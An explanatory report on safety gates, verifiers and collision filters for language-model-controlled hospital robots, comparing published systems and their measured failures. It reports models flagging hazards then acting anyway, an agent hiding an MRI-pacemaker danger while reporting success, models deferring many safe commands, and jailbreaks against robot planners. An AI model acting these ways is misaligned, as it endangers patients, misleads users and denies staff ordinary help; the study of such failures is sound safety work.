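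These checks run between actions, so they can be far apart in time. If the drive to bed 12 is a single 20-metre action, it takes at least 20 seconds at the robot's top speed of 1.0 m/s. The robot could pass within 0.2 m of a visitor halfway there and still satisfy the 0.5 m invariant when it arrives, so this rule also needs a check on the movement itself.

### Rules in temporal logic

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two earlier systems, RoboGuard and SELP. Both express rules as formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". An exclamation mark means "not", and an arrow means "if … then". Robot engineers already used such formulas to specify tasks and monitor safety rules before *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied them to robots driven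 by language models.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard. A designer gives it a few rules in plain words. In the main experiments there were three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A language model combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes formulas about the places and objects on it. To keep an exit clear, for example, it wrote:

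```
G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))
```

In words, this means that whenever the robot goes to doorway 1, it does something else at a later step.

RoboGuard joins all its formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton for the doorway formula alone needs only two states, which we can call "clear" and "blocked". Going to the doorway leads to "blocked", and any other action leads to "clear". The software follows the plan through the automaton one action at a time and passes it if it ends in "clear", so a plan whose last action is to drive to the doorway fails.

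The formula is weaker than the model's stated reason for it, which was that the robot must leave the doorway immediately. F only requires something else to happen eventually, so X, which requires it at the next step, would be closer. The formula also refers to actions rather than positions, so a robot that drove to the doorway and then answered a question there would seem to satisfy it without moving out of the way. The automaton would be working correctly in both cases, because the mistake was in the translation.

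Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the formulas, but they acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formulas match the designer's understanding of safety. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of safety checks for software agents, similarly states its guarantees relative to a fixed set of tests and does not present them as proof of safety in general.

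RoboGuard's own experiments concentrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded 92.3% of the time against the unprotected planner and 2.3% of the time with RoboGuard. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. In a separate test, removing step-by-step reasoning from the model that writes the formulas raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also let through all the safe tasks.

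Those safe tasks were errands such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. Bringing someone a cup is harder. In one published example, the model barred the robot from every region that contained a person, to avoid a collision. The model is not given the user's instruction, which protects it from malicious prompts but also prevents it from making an exception for a delivery. On the ward, the same reasoning would bar the robot from bed 12 because a patient is in it.

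*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, takes its rules from the user's command. In one example, a user tells a drone not to visit the black room before the orange room. The system translates this as `!black_room U orange_room`, or "stay out of the black room until you reach the orange room". To reduce mistakes, a language model paraphrases the command 20 times and writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. The software groups the logically equivalent formulas and uses one from the largest group. On the drone commands, this vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%.

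SELP then prevents the planner from choosing a forbidden step. For example, if the planner gives landmark A a probability of 75%, B 19% and D 4%, but going to A now would break a rule, the software sets A to zero and rescales the rest, so B rises to 76% and D to 16%. In drone tests, 95.2% of SELP's plans satisfied the user's constraints, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 alone. Wu and colleagues call this percentage the "safety rate", but they define safety as compliance with the command, so if a nurse asks for hot tea without adding any conditions, SELP has no safety rule to enforce.

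Linear temporal logic orders steps but does not measure metres or seconds. Signal temporal logic adds numbers and time limits, so it could express "stay at least 0.5 m away for the next 0.8 seconds". *STeP* (2026) uses it with vision-language models. On 49 combinations of task and constraint, the system had a violation rate of 20%, compared with 66% for a small vision-language-action model. Even 20% is far too high for a hospital.

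### How the three systems compared

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages of SafeGate on a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. Experts had labelled each command safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The published percentages correspond to 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, one short of the stated total. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, and all three systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, prompting each model to authorise, defer or reject commands.

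| System | Safe commands authorised | Safe commands deferred | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 79.5% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | cannot defer | 26.0% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | cannot defer | 39.0% | cannot defer |

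Neither SafeGate nor the two language models on their own authorised any of the 100 unsafe commands. SafeGate's advantage was that it asked fewer needless questions. If a ward gave its robot 100 safe errands a day and these rates held, SafeGate would defer about five of them and GPT-4o about 48. Staff who had to answer 48 needless questions a day would probably stop reading them carefully.

The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is less informative than it appears. SELP was designed to follow a user's constraints, so it accepted dangerous commands that broke none of them. RoboGuard's own experiments used seven kinds of harmful behaviour by a wheeled robot, such as hitting a person or blocking an exit, and its three rules cover these fairly well. The new benchmark also included manipulation and personal assistance, and Obi and colleagues do not list the rules they gave RoboGuard for it. RoboGuard's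 39% may therefore reflect those rules as much as the method.

They also tested the systems on 30 hazardous tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Some tasks combined elements that were harmless separately but dangerous together. Others left out a crucial fact, as in "bring the bottle to the person" without saying what the bottle contains. In the rest, the robot could do the task without incident but would leave a danger behind.

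SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks, and RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten tasks with missing information because it takes its constraints from the wording of the command, and those commands stated no constraints to violate. SELP rejected most of the tasks that would leave a danger behind.

Every simulated task was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. Obi and colleagues define their measure as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator, but SafeGate executed none, so its rate would be zero divided by zero. They appear to report the share of hazardous tasks each system authorised instead. In a later qualitative trial on a physical robot, they report that the templates helped to stop unsafe commands and that the system asked for new templates when it needed them, but they don't say how often either happened.

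### Where SafeGate could still fail

Every rule that rejects or defers a command depends on a hazard or missing fact in the model's list. If the list is empty, none of these rules applies, and R4 authorises the command. The contract consists of conditions from the matching templates, so it is empty too. The plan then passes verification, and the monitor has nothing to enforce. If the model overlooks a hazard in the first stage, the other five stages can therefore miss it too.

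The benchmark is encouraging on this point, since the model evidently listed enough to block all 100 unsafe commands. But Obi and colleagues both wrote the templates and assembled the benchmark, and they do not describe holding out any commands during development. RoboGuard's results suggest that someone else's commands would be a harder test. Even with zero failures in 100 on such a test, the true failure rate could still be above zero.

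The results for ambiguous commands are more worrying. SafeGate deferred only 13 of the 46, although the correct response was to ask for more information. Obi and colleagues say that it authorised those it could resolve by structured reasoning and that its deferrals need further work. They do not report how many of the other 33 it authorised and how many it rejected. This matters because a wrong authorisation could scald the patient, whereas a needless rejection sends the nurse to the kitchen. GPT-4o alone deferred 42 of the 46, so the same model could often detect missing information. SafeGate's perfect score on the ten simulated tasks with missing information is hard to reconcile with its 13 deferrals here, unless the gaps in those tasks were easier to detect or SafeGate rejected some of the tasks for other reasons.

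Newer models probably list more hazards than GPT-4o, but they still miss some. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models harmful tasks, first as text requests and then while the models controlled a robot. In simulation, the models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% when they controlled the robot. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. On the physical robot, the models complied in 174 runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cite these hazards when asked in text.

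This supports SafeGate's decision to have a model list the hazards in text before planning begins. It also shows what could go wrong with the scene description. In Sun and colleagues' physical trials, the most common failure was a model misidentifying an object. Two models took a baby doll for a bag. If the software that describes the ward writes "cup" and omits that the cup is steaming, the hazard analysis lacks the most important fact.

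The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that a model that judges plans may share the planner's weaknesses if both rely on the same underlying model, prompts or source of information. It also says the main bottleneck for checks of this kind is the difficulty of writing a complete set of rules.

### Choosing when to ask

SafeGate's rules do not weigh the cost of a question against the cost of an accident. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the decision from those costs instead. The method estimates the probability that a command is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. Derner used these costs:

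| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the cup command has a 90% chance of being clear, a 5% chance of being ambiguous and a 5% chance of being unsafe. The expected costs are:

- Execute: 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.25
- Ask: 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.00
- Refuse: 0.90 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.75

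The robot should ask. If the chances were 98%, 1% and 1%, the expected penalty would be 0.25 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so it should go ahead. A hospital that considered an unsafe delivery five times as bad could raise the penalty for one from 20 to 100. The expected penalty for executing would then be 1.05, and the robot would ask even at those odds. The hospital can do this without refitting the part of the system that estimates the probabilities.

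This works only if the probabilities are good. CATWAY has a language model classify the command ten times and score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It then combines the answers with a formula that Derner fitted to 432 labelled household commands. In tests on text, with three small models in two configurations each, it executed none of 142 unsafe commands, but only 72% of the clear household commands on average.

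Derner also tested a sequence of three yes/no questions, inspired by SafeGate, on whether the command was unsafe, infeasible or ambiguous. Across the six configurations, the sequence executed unsafe commands five times in 852 decisions. Its average cost per household command was 0.48, against 0.28 for CATWAY. On commands for two robots outside the home, the figures were 0.40 and 0.05. The sequence had no hazard matrix or templates, so these numbers do not measure SafeGate itself. They suggest that a gate that weighs costs can outperform a fixed order of questions, though it uses eleven model outputs per decision instead of three.

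Asking a question protects the patient only if the answer can change what the robot does. In Derner's tests, a scripted person answered questions about unsafe commands by insisting that the robot go ahead, but CATWAY executed none of the commands. The robot should also stay still while it waits for an answer. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), an agent that receives an ambiguous request may consult the robot's perception system or ask the user, but it cannot use the tools that move the robot.

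### Rules written in advance and hazards found on the spot

People can read, test and approve a rule that exists before the command arrives. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into such checks. If a robot is about to combine hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the check blocks the transfer. Many hospital rules would also convert easily. For example, before setting down a drink, a robot could look up whether the patient is fasting without using a language model.

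Simple checks may be able to enforce more safety requirements than many researchers assume. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written security and safety requirements in three benchmarks for software agents. Fixed rules could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to an action. When the requirements appeared only in the model's prompt, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The study excluded robots, whose rules often depend on what the cameras can recognise, so the share that fixed rules could enforce could well be lower for robots on a ward.

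A model that checks each new situation for hazards can find hazardous combinations that no written rule covers. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks every action this way. A vision-language model examines the instruction, the current camera view and the proposed action, predicts what could go wrong, and blocks the action or has the robot make a new plan. However, Hong and colleagues argue that a check cannot guarantee anything if a language model writes its rules or carries them out, even when the rest of the software is deterministic. This objection also applies to RoboGuard and SafeGate, because their exact checks start from a model's output.

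Rules written during an errand also complicate the morning checksum comparison. A hospital can approve a file of fixed rules and confirm that the robot has loaded it, but it can't approve in advance a contract that SafeGate will write later for a particular errand. It can instead approve the templates, decision rules, prompt and language model version, and keep the finished contract with the record of that errand.

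The hospital could combine the approaches by putting its standing rules into every contract and letting the model add conditions but never remove any. The fasting check and the distance rule would then apply even if the hazard list were empty. Each extra condition can block a harmless errand, as RoboGuard's ban on regions with people in them would. The hospital should therefore test the combined rules on ordinary deliveries as well as dangerous ones.

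## Checking the proposed motion before it is released

SafeGate can approve the step "drive to bed 12" without any information about the path that the wheels and arm will take. Software can check that path against the furniture, the people nearby and the speed limits only after the model has produced a chunk or a planner has produced a trajectory. The tools differ most in what a pass means. It may be a mathematical proof that the robot will not hit anything, a probability, or only a high score from another neural network. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that verdicts become less credible as they take fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. A check on every chunk has to be early and frequent, so this trade-off is hard to avoid.

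### What a sampled check can miss

Trajectory checks usually test the robot's position at a series of moments. Each test takes microseconds, but these checks don't test the motion between those moments.

Suppose the hospital robot's arm moves sideways at its limit of 250 mm/s and the software tests its position every 50 milliseconds, once per action. The gripper travels 12.5 mm between tests. One fingertip is 6 mm thick, and an infusion line 4 mm thick hangs ahead of it, between the 13 mm and 17 mm marks. At one test, the front of the fingertip is at 12.5 mm, just short of the line. At the next, the front is at 25 mm and the back is at 19 mm, so the whole fingertip is past the line. The software finds no collision at either test, even though the fingertip hit the line between them.

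Testing positions closer together along the path shortens the gaps between them, but the robot can still hit something in a gap. This can happen even with large obstacles, because an elbow moving along a curve can clip the corner of a shelf between two clear positions.

### Proving a whole trajectory clear

Amice, Werner and Tedrake (2023), in *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second*, describe a method developed at MIT that never passes a colliding trajectory, provided its model of the robot and the room is right. The software needs the shapes of the robot and the obstacles, divided into convex pieces (shapes without dents), and a trajectory written as polynomials in time. Two convex pieces are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them. MIT's *Method rapidly verifies that a robot will avoid collisions* compares the plane to a sheet of paper held between the robot and the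 obstacle. The sheet has to move with the arm, so the software looks for a plane whose position and tilt also change as polynomials in time:

a(t)·x + b(t) > 0 for every point x of the robot piece,
a(t)·x + b(t) < 0 for every point x of the obstacle,

at every moment t from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end).

Checking for collisions then means checking whether certain polynomials stay positive. As a simplified example, suppose the gap between the gripper and a cabinet, in millimetres, is 25t² − 20t + 5. This equals (5t − 2)² + 1, and a square is never negative, so the gap is at least 1 mm at every moment, including those between samples. If the cabinet were 2 mm closer, the gap would be (5t − 2)² − 1. This is 3 mm at the start and 8 mm at the end, but it is negative between t = 0.2 and t = 0.6, so no such proof exists.

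A polynomial of even degree stays at or above zero from t = 0 to t = 1 exactly when it equals λ(t) + t(1 − t)ν(t), where λ and ν are sums of squares. An optimisation program has to work to find λ and ν, but anyone can check the result by multiplying out the expression. The pair could therefore go into an evidence record as a certificate, and a verifier would not have to trust the software that produced it.

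Amice and colleagues took 1.211 seconds on a laptop to certify a plan for two arms reaching into a shelf. They checked 246 pairs of pieces, and each check on a segment of the search took between 0.66 and 297 milliseconds. Certifying a smoother, 30-part trajectory for one arm took 8.99 seconds. In a second version that differed by at most 20 mm, the software certified 28 parts and rejected the two that hit the shelf. The method can also reject a safe movement. It certified 31 of the 105 segments in the two-arm search. Dense sampling found collisions in 72 of the other 74, and the remaining two may have been safe.

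These times suit a movement planned in advance better than a chunk that lasts 0.8 seconds. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, use simpler geometry to get a faster proof. LARC begins with the whole trajectory as one interval. It wraps each part of the arm in a capsule, places the capsule where that part will be halfway through the interval, and enlarges it by the furthest the part could travel in half the interval:

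b = τ × Σ aⱼωⱼ

Here τ is half the length of the interval, ωⱼ is the top speed of joint j during it, and aⱼ is the greatest distance from that joint's axis to any point of the capsule. The interval passes if every enlarged capsule stays more than 10 mm from the obstacles. Otherwise LARC cuts the interval in half and tests both halves, repeating this up to nine levels deep.

Suppose the gripper moves 100 mm straight towards a shelf in 0.8 seconds, speeding up steadily to 250 mm/s and then slowing to a stop 20 mm short of it. Treating the gripper as a single point gives these tests:

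| Interval | Position halfway through | Furthest possible reach | Gap to the shelf at 120 mm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.8 s | 50 mm | 150 mm | none | split |
| 0–0.4 s | 12.5 mm | 62.5 mm | 57.5 mm | pass |
| 0.4–0.8 s | 87.5 mm | 137.5 mm | none | split |
| 0.4–0.6 s | 71.9 mm | 96.9 mm | 23.1 mm | pass |
| 0.6–0.8 s | 96.9 mm | 109.4 mm | 10.6 mm | pass |

Five tests prove that the gripper keeps its 10 mm clearance throughout. With the infusion line, further splitting would not help, because the interval containing the contact would fail at every level.

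LARC took a median of 81.8 milliseconds per trajectory on 160 simulated trajectories. It certified none of the 21 in which a separate dense check found a collision. It also rejected 27 of the 139 that the dense check found clear, including 22 of the 80 that came from an ordinary planner. None of these rejections occurred in the scene with no obstacles near the arm, so on a ward robot LARC would mostly block safe motions in tight places, such as around a bed.

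A probabilistic safety guarantee can allow far more collisions than it suggests. *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined a planner that builds movements from regions of space that are only probably free of collisions. Only 3.2% of the samples taken at the interfaces between regions were in collision, but 18 of 29 planned movements drove the arms through shelves, by up to 91 mm. The planner reported these movements as successes. The small error rate may have led to so many collisions because a movement that crosses several regions has several chances to meet a flaw.

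### Slowing down near a person

LARC's proof assumes that obstacles stay still, so it is of little use for keeping a robot 0.5 m from a patient who may sit up. A control barrier function deals with moving people by limiting how quickly the robot may reduce its remaining safety margin.

Let x stand for the positions of the robot and the person. The function h(x) is zero or more when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. For the distance rule, h(x) = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. The filter permits a command only if

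dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. While h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

If the robot drives straight at someone who is standing still, the distance shrinks at the robot's speed v. The condition then becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). If the person also walks towards the robot at speed w, it becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5) − w. With α set to 2 per second and the base limited to 1.0 m/s, the filter gives these top speeds:

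| Distance | h | Person standing still | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 | 0.5 m/s | stop |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | back away at 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | stop | back away at 0.5 m/s |

The filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed. At 0.75 m from a person standing still, it would cut a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leave a proposed 0.3 m/s unchanged.

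The filter has to check each action, because a speed that is safe now may not stay safe for a whole chunk. At 1.0 m from the person, the filter permits 1.0 m/s. If the robot held that speed for 0.8 seconds, it would end up 0.2 m away. If the filter instead recalculates every 50 milliseconds, h shrinks by at most a tenth each time and never reaches zero. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, likewise argue that checking only whole chunks limits a robot's response to people entering its workspace. Their filter runs 150 times a second on chunks of 16 actions. The calculation above assumes that the wheels reach the commanded speed at once, so a real robot needs an extra margin for braking.

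Sometimes no permitted command exists. If someone walks at 1.2 m/s towards a robot that is already 0.5 m away, the robot would have to reverse at 1.2 m/s, which is above its limit. Designers need to decide in advance what the robot does then. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that, in this case, executes the model's original action and logs the event. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but on a ward the robot should at least stop driving towards the person.

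### AEGIS and its successors

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as probable errors and fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. A second ellipsoid covers the gripper, and h measures how well a plane separates the two.

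Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it and each ellipsoid encloses its object. The filter itself takes 0.356 milliseconds per action. In 1,600 simulated episodes with the gripper free to move and turn, the robot avoided collisions in 68.9% with the filter and 17.1% without it. The filter also raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer hid the object it was looking for by knocking things over.

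The collision rate was 31% despite the proof because the test scenes often broke the proof's assumptions. Hu and colleagues blame misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and ellipsoids that were too small after the software discarded points. The rest of the arm also had no protection. Later tests suggest that misidentified obstacles were not the main problem. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle every time, and it still had collisions in 27% of episodes. They also changed other parts of the test, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

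Protecting more of the robot considerably reduces collisions. VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. It avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, but in only 76.7% without protection for the held object. That protection seems worth having for a robot that carries cups. But the robot completed fewer tasks with VLPSA than with AEGIS in the same tests (55.5% compared with 68.1%), often because the filter kept it away from an object it was trying to pick up.

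Agarwal measured how position errors affect a filter's ability to prevent collisions. The filter kept 72.6% of its reduction in collisions when the obstacle's ellipsoid was shifted by 50 mm, but only 27.6% when the obstacle itself moved 50 mm and the filter continued to use the old position. Agarwal's own filter therefore tracks the obstacle as it moves and guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. Across six test conditions, five of them with moving obstacles, it cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%, compared with 35.74% for AEGIS.

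Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Model Already Knows* that their filter's tracker can confuse objects when something blocks the view. Even better perception would not prevent every collision. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the collision rate was still 18.43% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and movement from the simulator. Agarwal counted any push of more than 1 mm as a collision, so many of these were light touches, but the proof does not allow for light touches either. Agarwal's filter sends commands in steps, only approximates how the forearm will move and does not guard the upper arm.

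### Verifying a small part of the policy

Engineers cannot prove much about a large vision-language-action model, because the tools for verifying neural networks work only on small ones. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) addresses this with FEARL, a design that splits the policy in two. A large model processes the images and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units each, then chooses the action using that list and readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as laser distances.

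A rule for the small network might forbid "forward" whenever the front distance is below 0.3 m. The verifier tests whether the network satisfies the rule for every possible list from the large model. If it does, the network will not choose "forward" below that distance, even if the large model mislabels a patient as a curtain.

The verification happens once, before deployment. In simulation, it took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and certified 78.9% to 99.4% of all possible inputs. When the robot receives an input outside the certified region, a separate shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The simulated robots broke no safety rules with the shield. The shield replaced at most about 1% of actions, but one robot's success rate still fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a physical wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a 27.8%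 collision rate without it. With 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15%.

The certificate is probabilistic. The verifier samples the network's inputs and aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is wrongly certified. That 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, and a robot may spend much of its time among those inputs. Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by multiplying three numbers: the wrongly certified share, the certified volume, and how strongly the robot's time concentrates on any one kind of input. If that concentration is at most ten times the average, the bound for the 78.9% case is 0.005 × 0.789 × 10, or about 3.9% of steps. This limit is loose, and the simulated robots did far better, but it is much weaker than a reader might expect from the 99.99% figure.

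The check also depends on what the safety sensors can measure. The simulated indoor robot had 11 laser rays across 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a drip stand could fit between them, just as the infusion line fitted between two samples. The rules are also limited to quantities the sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table, a requirement that can't be written in terms of distance readings.

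### Guessing what a person will do

A filter that guards against everything a person could do will often stop the robot unnecessarily. A less cautious filter predicts what the person intends and guards only against the likely movements, but someone then has to estimate how often a wrong prediction leads to harm.

Conformal prediction does this with a record of past errors. Suppose software predicts where a visitor will be in 0.8 seconds, and engineers compare 99 of its predictions with where the visitors were. The 95th smallest error is 12 cm. If the next visitor behaves like those in the record, the error has at least a 95% chance of being 12 cm or less. The robot could therefore stay 0.62 m from the predicted position instead of 0.5 m.

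Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, applies the idea to a filter for a car that meets someone crossing the road. The filter estimates whether the person is a pedestrian or is riding a Segway, and stops guarding against a Segway's higher speed once that possibility falls below 20%. To certify the filter, Hu simulates N encounters and counts the k that end in a collision or with the car leaving the road. The true failure rate is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

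Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures in N encounters if the true failure rate were ε. With no failures, it equals (1 − ε)ᴺ, so certifying 99% safety at 99.999% confidence takes 1,146 encounters without a failure.

Hu's filter failed in 438 of 20,000 encounters, which is few enough to certify 97.34% safety at that confidence. Most failures came from wrong guesses. When the guess was wrong, 338 of 475 encounters were unsafe, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict when the guess would be unreliable and excluded those situations. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000, few enough to certify 99.21% safety. In the roughly 5% of situations that were excluded, the car must hand over control or use a more cautious filter.

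A hospital needs to convert a percentage like this into a number of incidents before judging it. If the ward robot met 100 people a day and failed at the certified limit of 0.79%, it would break a safety rule about four times every five days on average. The guarantee also covers only the behaviour in the simulation. Hu tested the car against a simulated person trained to deceive it, which is a demanding test, but the percentage is still an average over that person's behaviour and does not cover the worst thing a confused patient might do.

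### Scoring chunks with another model

A learned verifier can check a proposed motion without a map of obstacles or written rules. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, trained one to score chunks of five actions before the robot executes them. It takes in the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and the proposed chunk, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 and an estimate of how much the chunk will help the task. A chunk passes if its confidence is 0.275 or above. Otherwise the robot's model proposes another, up to a limit of five.

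On a separate test set, Pre-VLA let through 2.00% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.91% of the valid ones. Its accuracy was 95.42%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of invalid chunks it caught with the share of its rejections that were right, was 0.8303. The hospital robot starts 4,500 chunks an hour. If 5% were invalid, as in the original training data, then at these rates Pre-VLA would let through between four and five invalid chunks an hour and reject about 210 valid ones, nearly as many as the invalid chunks it caught.

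Adding Pre-VLA raised average task success in simulation from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several chunks brought no consistent gain, so the verifier's scores are informative. But "valid" here means useful for the task. Sun and colleagues took their labels from a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and added a penalty for chunks shortly before a failure. They gave the verifier no speed limit or minimum distance and published no collision rate, so the robot could have become better at its tasks without becoming safer for people nearby.

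The scheduler around the verifier is also unsuitable as a safety gate. It leaves the verifier off for the first 20 steps, when a pre-motion check should apply. If every candidate fails, it executes the one with the best estimated benefit. A hospital could instead run the verifier from the first step and keep the robot still after five failures.

Scoring one chunk takes 183.9 milliseconds on average. With the repeated proposals, a whole step takes 1,098 milliseconds instead of 614. The hospital robot's chunks last 800 milliseconds, so at these speeds it would have to pause between chunks.

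### When the robot has a person in the wrong place

| Check | What it examines | What a pass provides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amice and colleagues' certificate | A whole trajectory among known shapes | Proof | 1.2 s for a two-arm plan |
| LARC | A whole trajectory among still obstacles | Proof | 82 ms (median) |
| AEGIS | One action near one obstacle | Proof for the gripper only | 0.36 ms, plus perception |
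| FEARL | A small network, for all its inputs | Probability | Up to 55 minutes, once |
| Hu's certification | 20,000 simulated encounters | Probability | Before deployment |
| Pre-VLA | One chunk with its images and instruction | Score | 184 ms |

Suppose a patient is 1.0 m from the robot, but the perception software puts the patient 1.3 m away. Both trajectory certificates would still be valid proofs, but only for the estimated position. The certified path could go through the patient's actual position.

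The barrier filter would calculate h as 0.8 instead of 0.5. It would correctly slow the robot as the estimated distance approached 0.5 m, but the real distance would then be approaching 0.2 m. Designers can prevent this by subtracting the largest likely error from h. With a 30 cm allowance, the robot would stay at least an estimated 0.8 m from everyone, which might stop it from using a narrow aisle.

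If the mistake came from the cameras, it would not affect FEARL's small network, because the network's certificate covers every output of the large model. The certificate would not hold if a laser reading were 30 cm too long. Hu's percentage would account for the error only if the simulated encounters had included errors of that size and frequency.

Pre-VLA uses the same kind of camera images as the model it checks, so both may get the distance wrong in the same way. Its score could stay high despite the error, and the score doesn't include a distance that an engineer could compare with a reading from another sensor.

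## Showing that the check ran on this inference: signed records and hardware attestation

The software that checks a chunk has the result immediately, but a nurse, an inspector or an accident investigator needs evidence that the check examined that particular chunk and passed it. The weakest evidence is a statement by the robot's own model that it considered safety. An ordinary log is better, and a signed record is better still, because nobody without the signing key can change it unnoticed. An attestation from protected hardware adds evidence of which program produced the record.

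### The model's own statement

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Experiments suggest that this reasoning would be poor evidence of a safety check, even if the hospital robot's model wrote "there is a patient nearby, so I will move slowly" before a chunk.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, five times each. The model attempted all 15 tasks and completed four, failing at the rest only because it handled the objects badly. It mentioned the harm in its notes and reasoning summaries in 3 of 464 calls. In one of these, while moving unlabelled vitamin tablets to a children's snack bowl, it wrote "I must consider safety and dosage before proceeding", but it never did so. A search of the notes for signs of caution would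 have found 44 sentences, but 42 of them concerned the arm's own movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade.

A model can also identify a danger correctly and go ahead anyway. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which something in the scene made an innocent instruction dangerous. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when Alt asked them in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for the increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, planned to mention this in its final report, then poured the bleach anyway. *SEAM* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that operate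 computer screens. One wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking and reported success without telling the user about the danger.

In vision-language-action models, the kind the hospital robot uses, the written reasoning may have little influence on the movement. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this by steering models towards correct reasoning as they wrote it. In a driving model, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on difficult routes fell by 30.4%. In a model for a robot arm, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed about as many tasks as before. In one case, the arm's model wrongly stated that it had grasped a box of cream cheese, and correcting the statement hardly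 changed the next chunk of actions.

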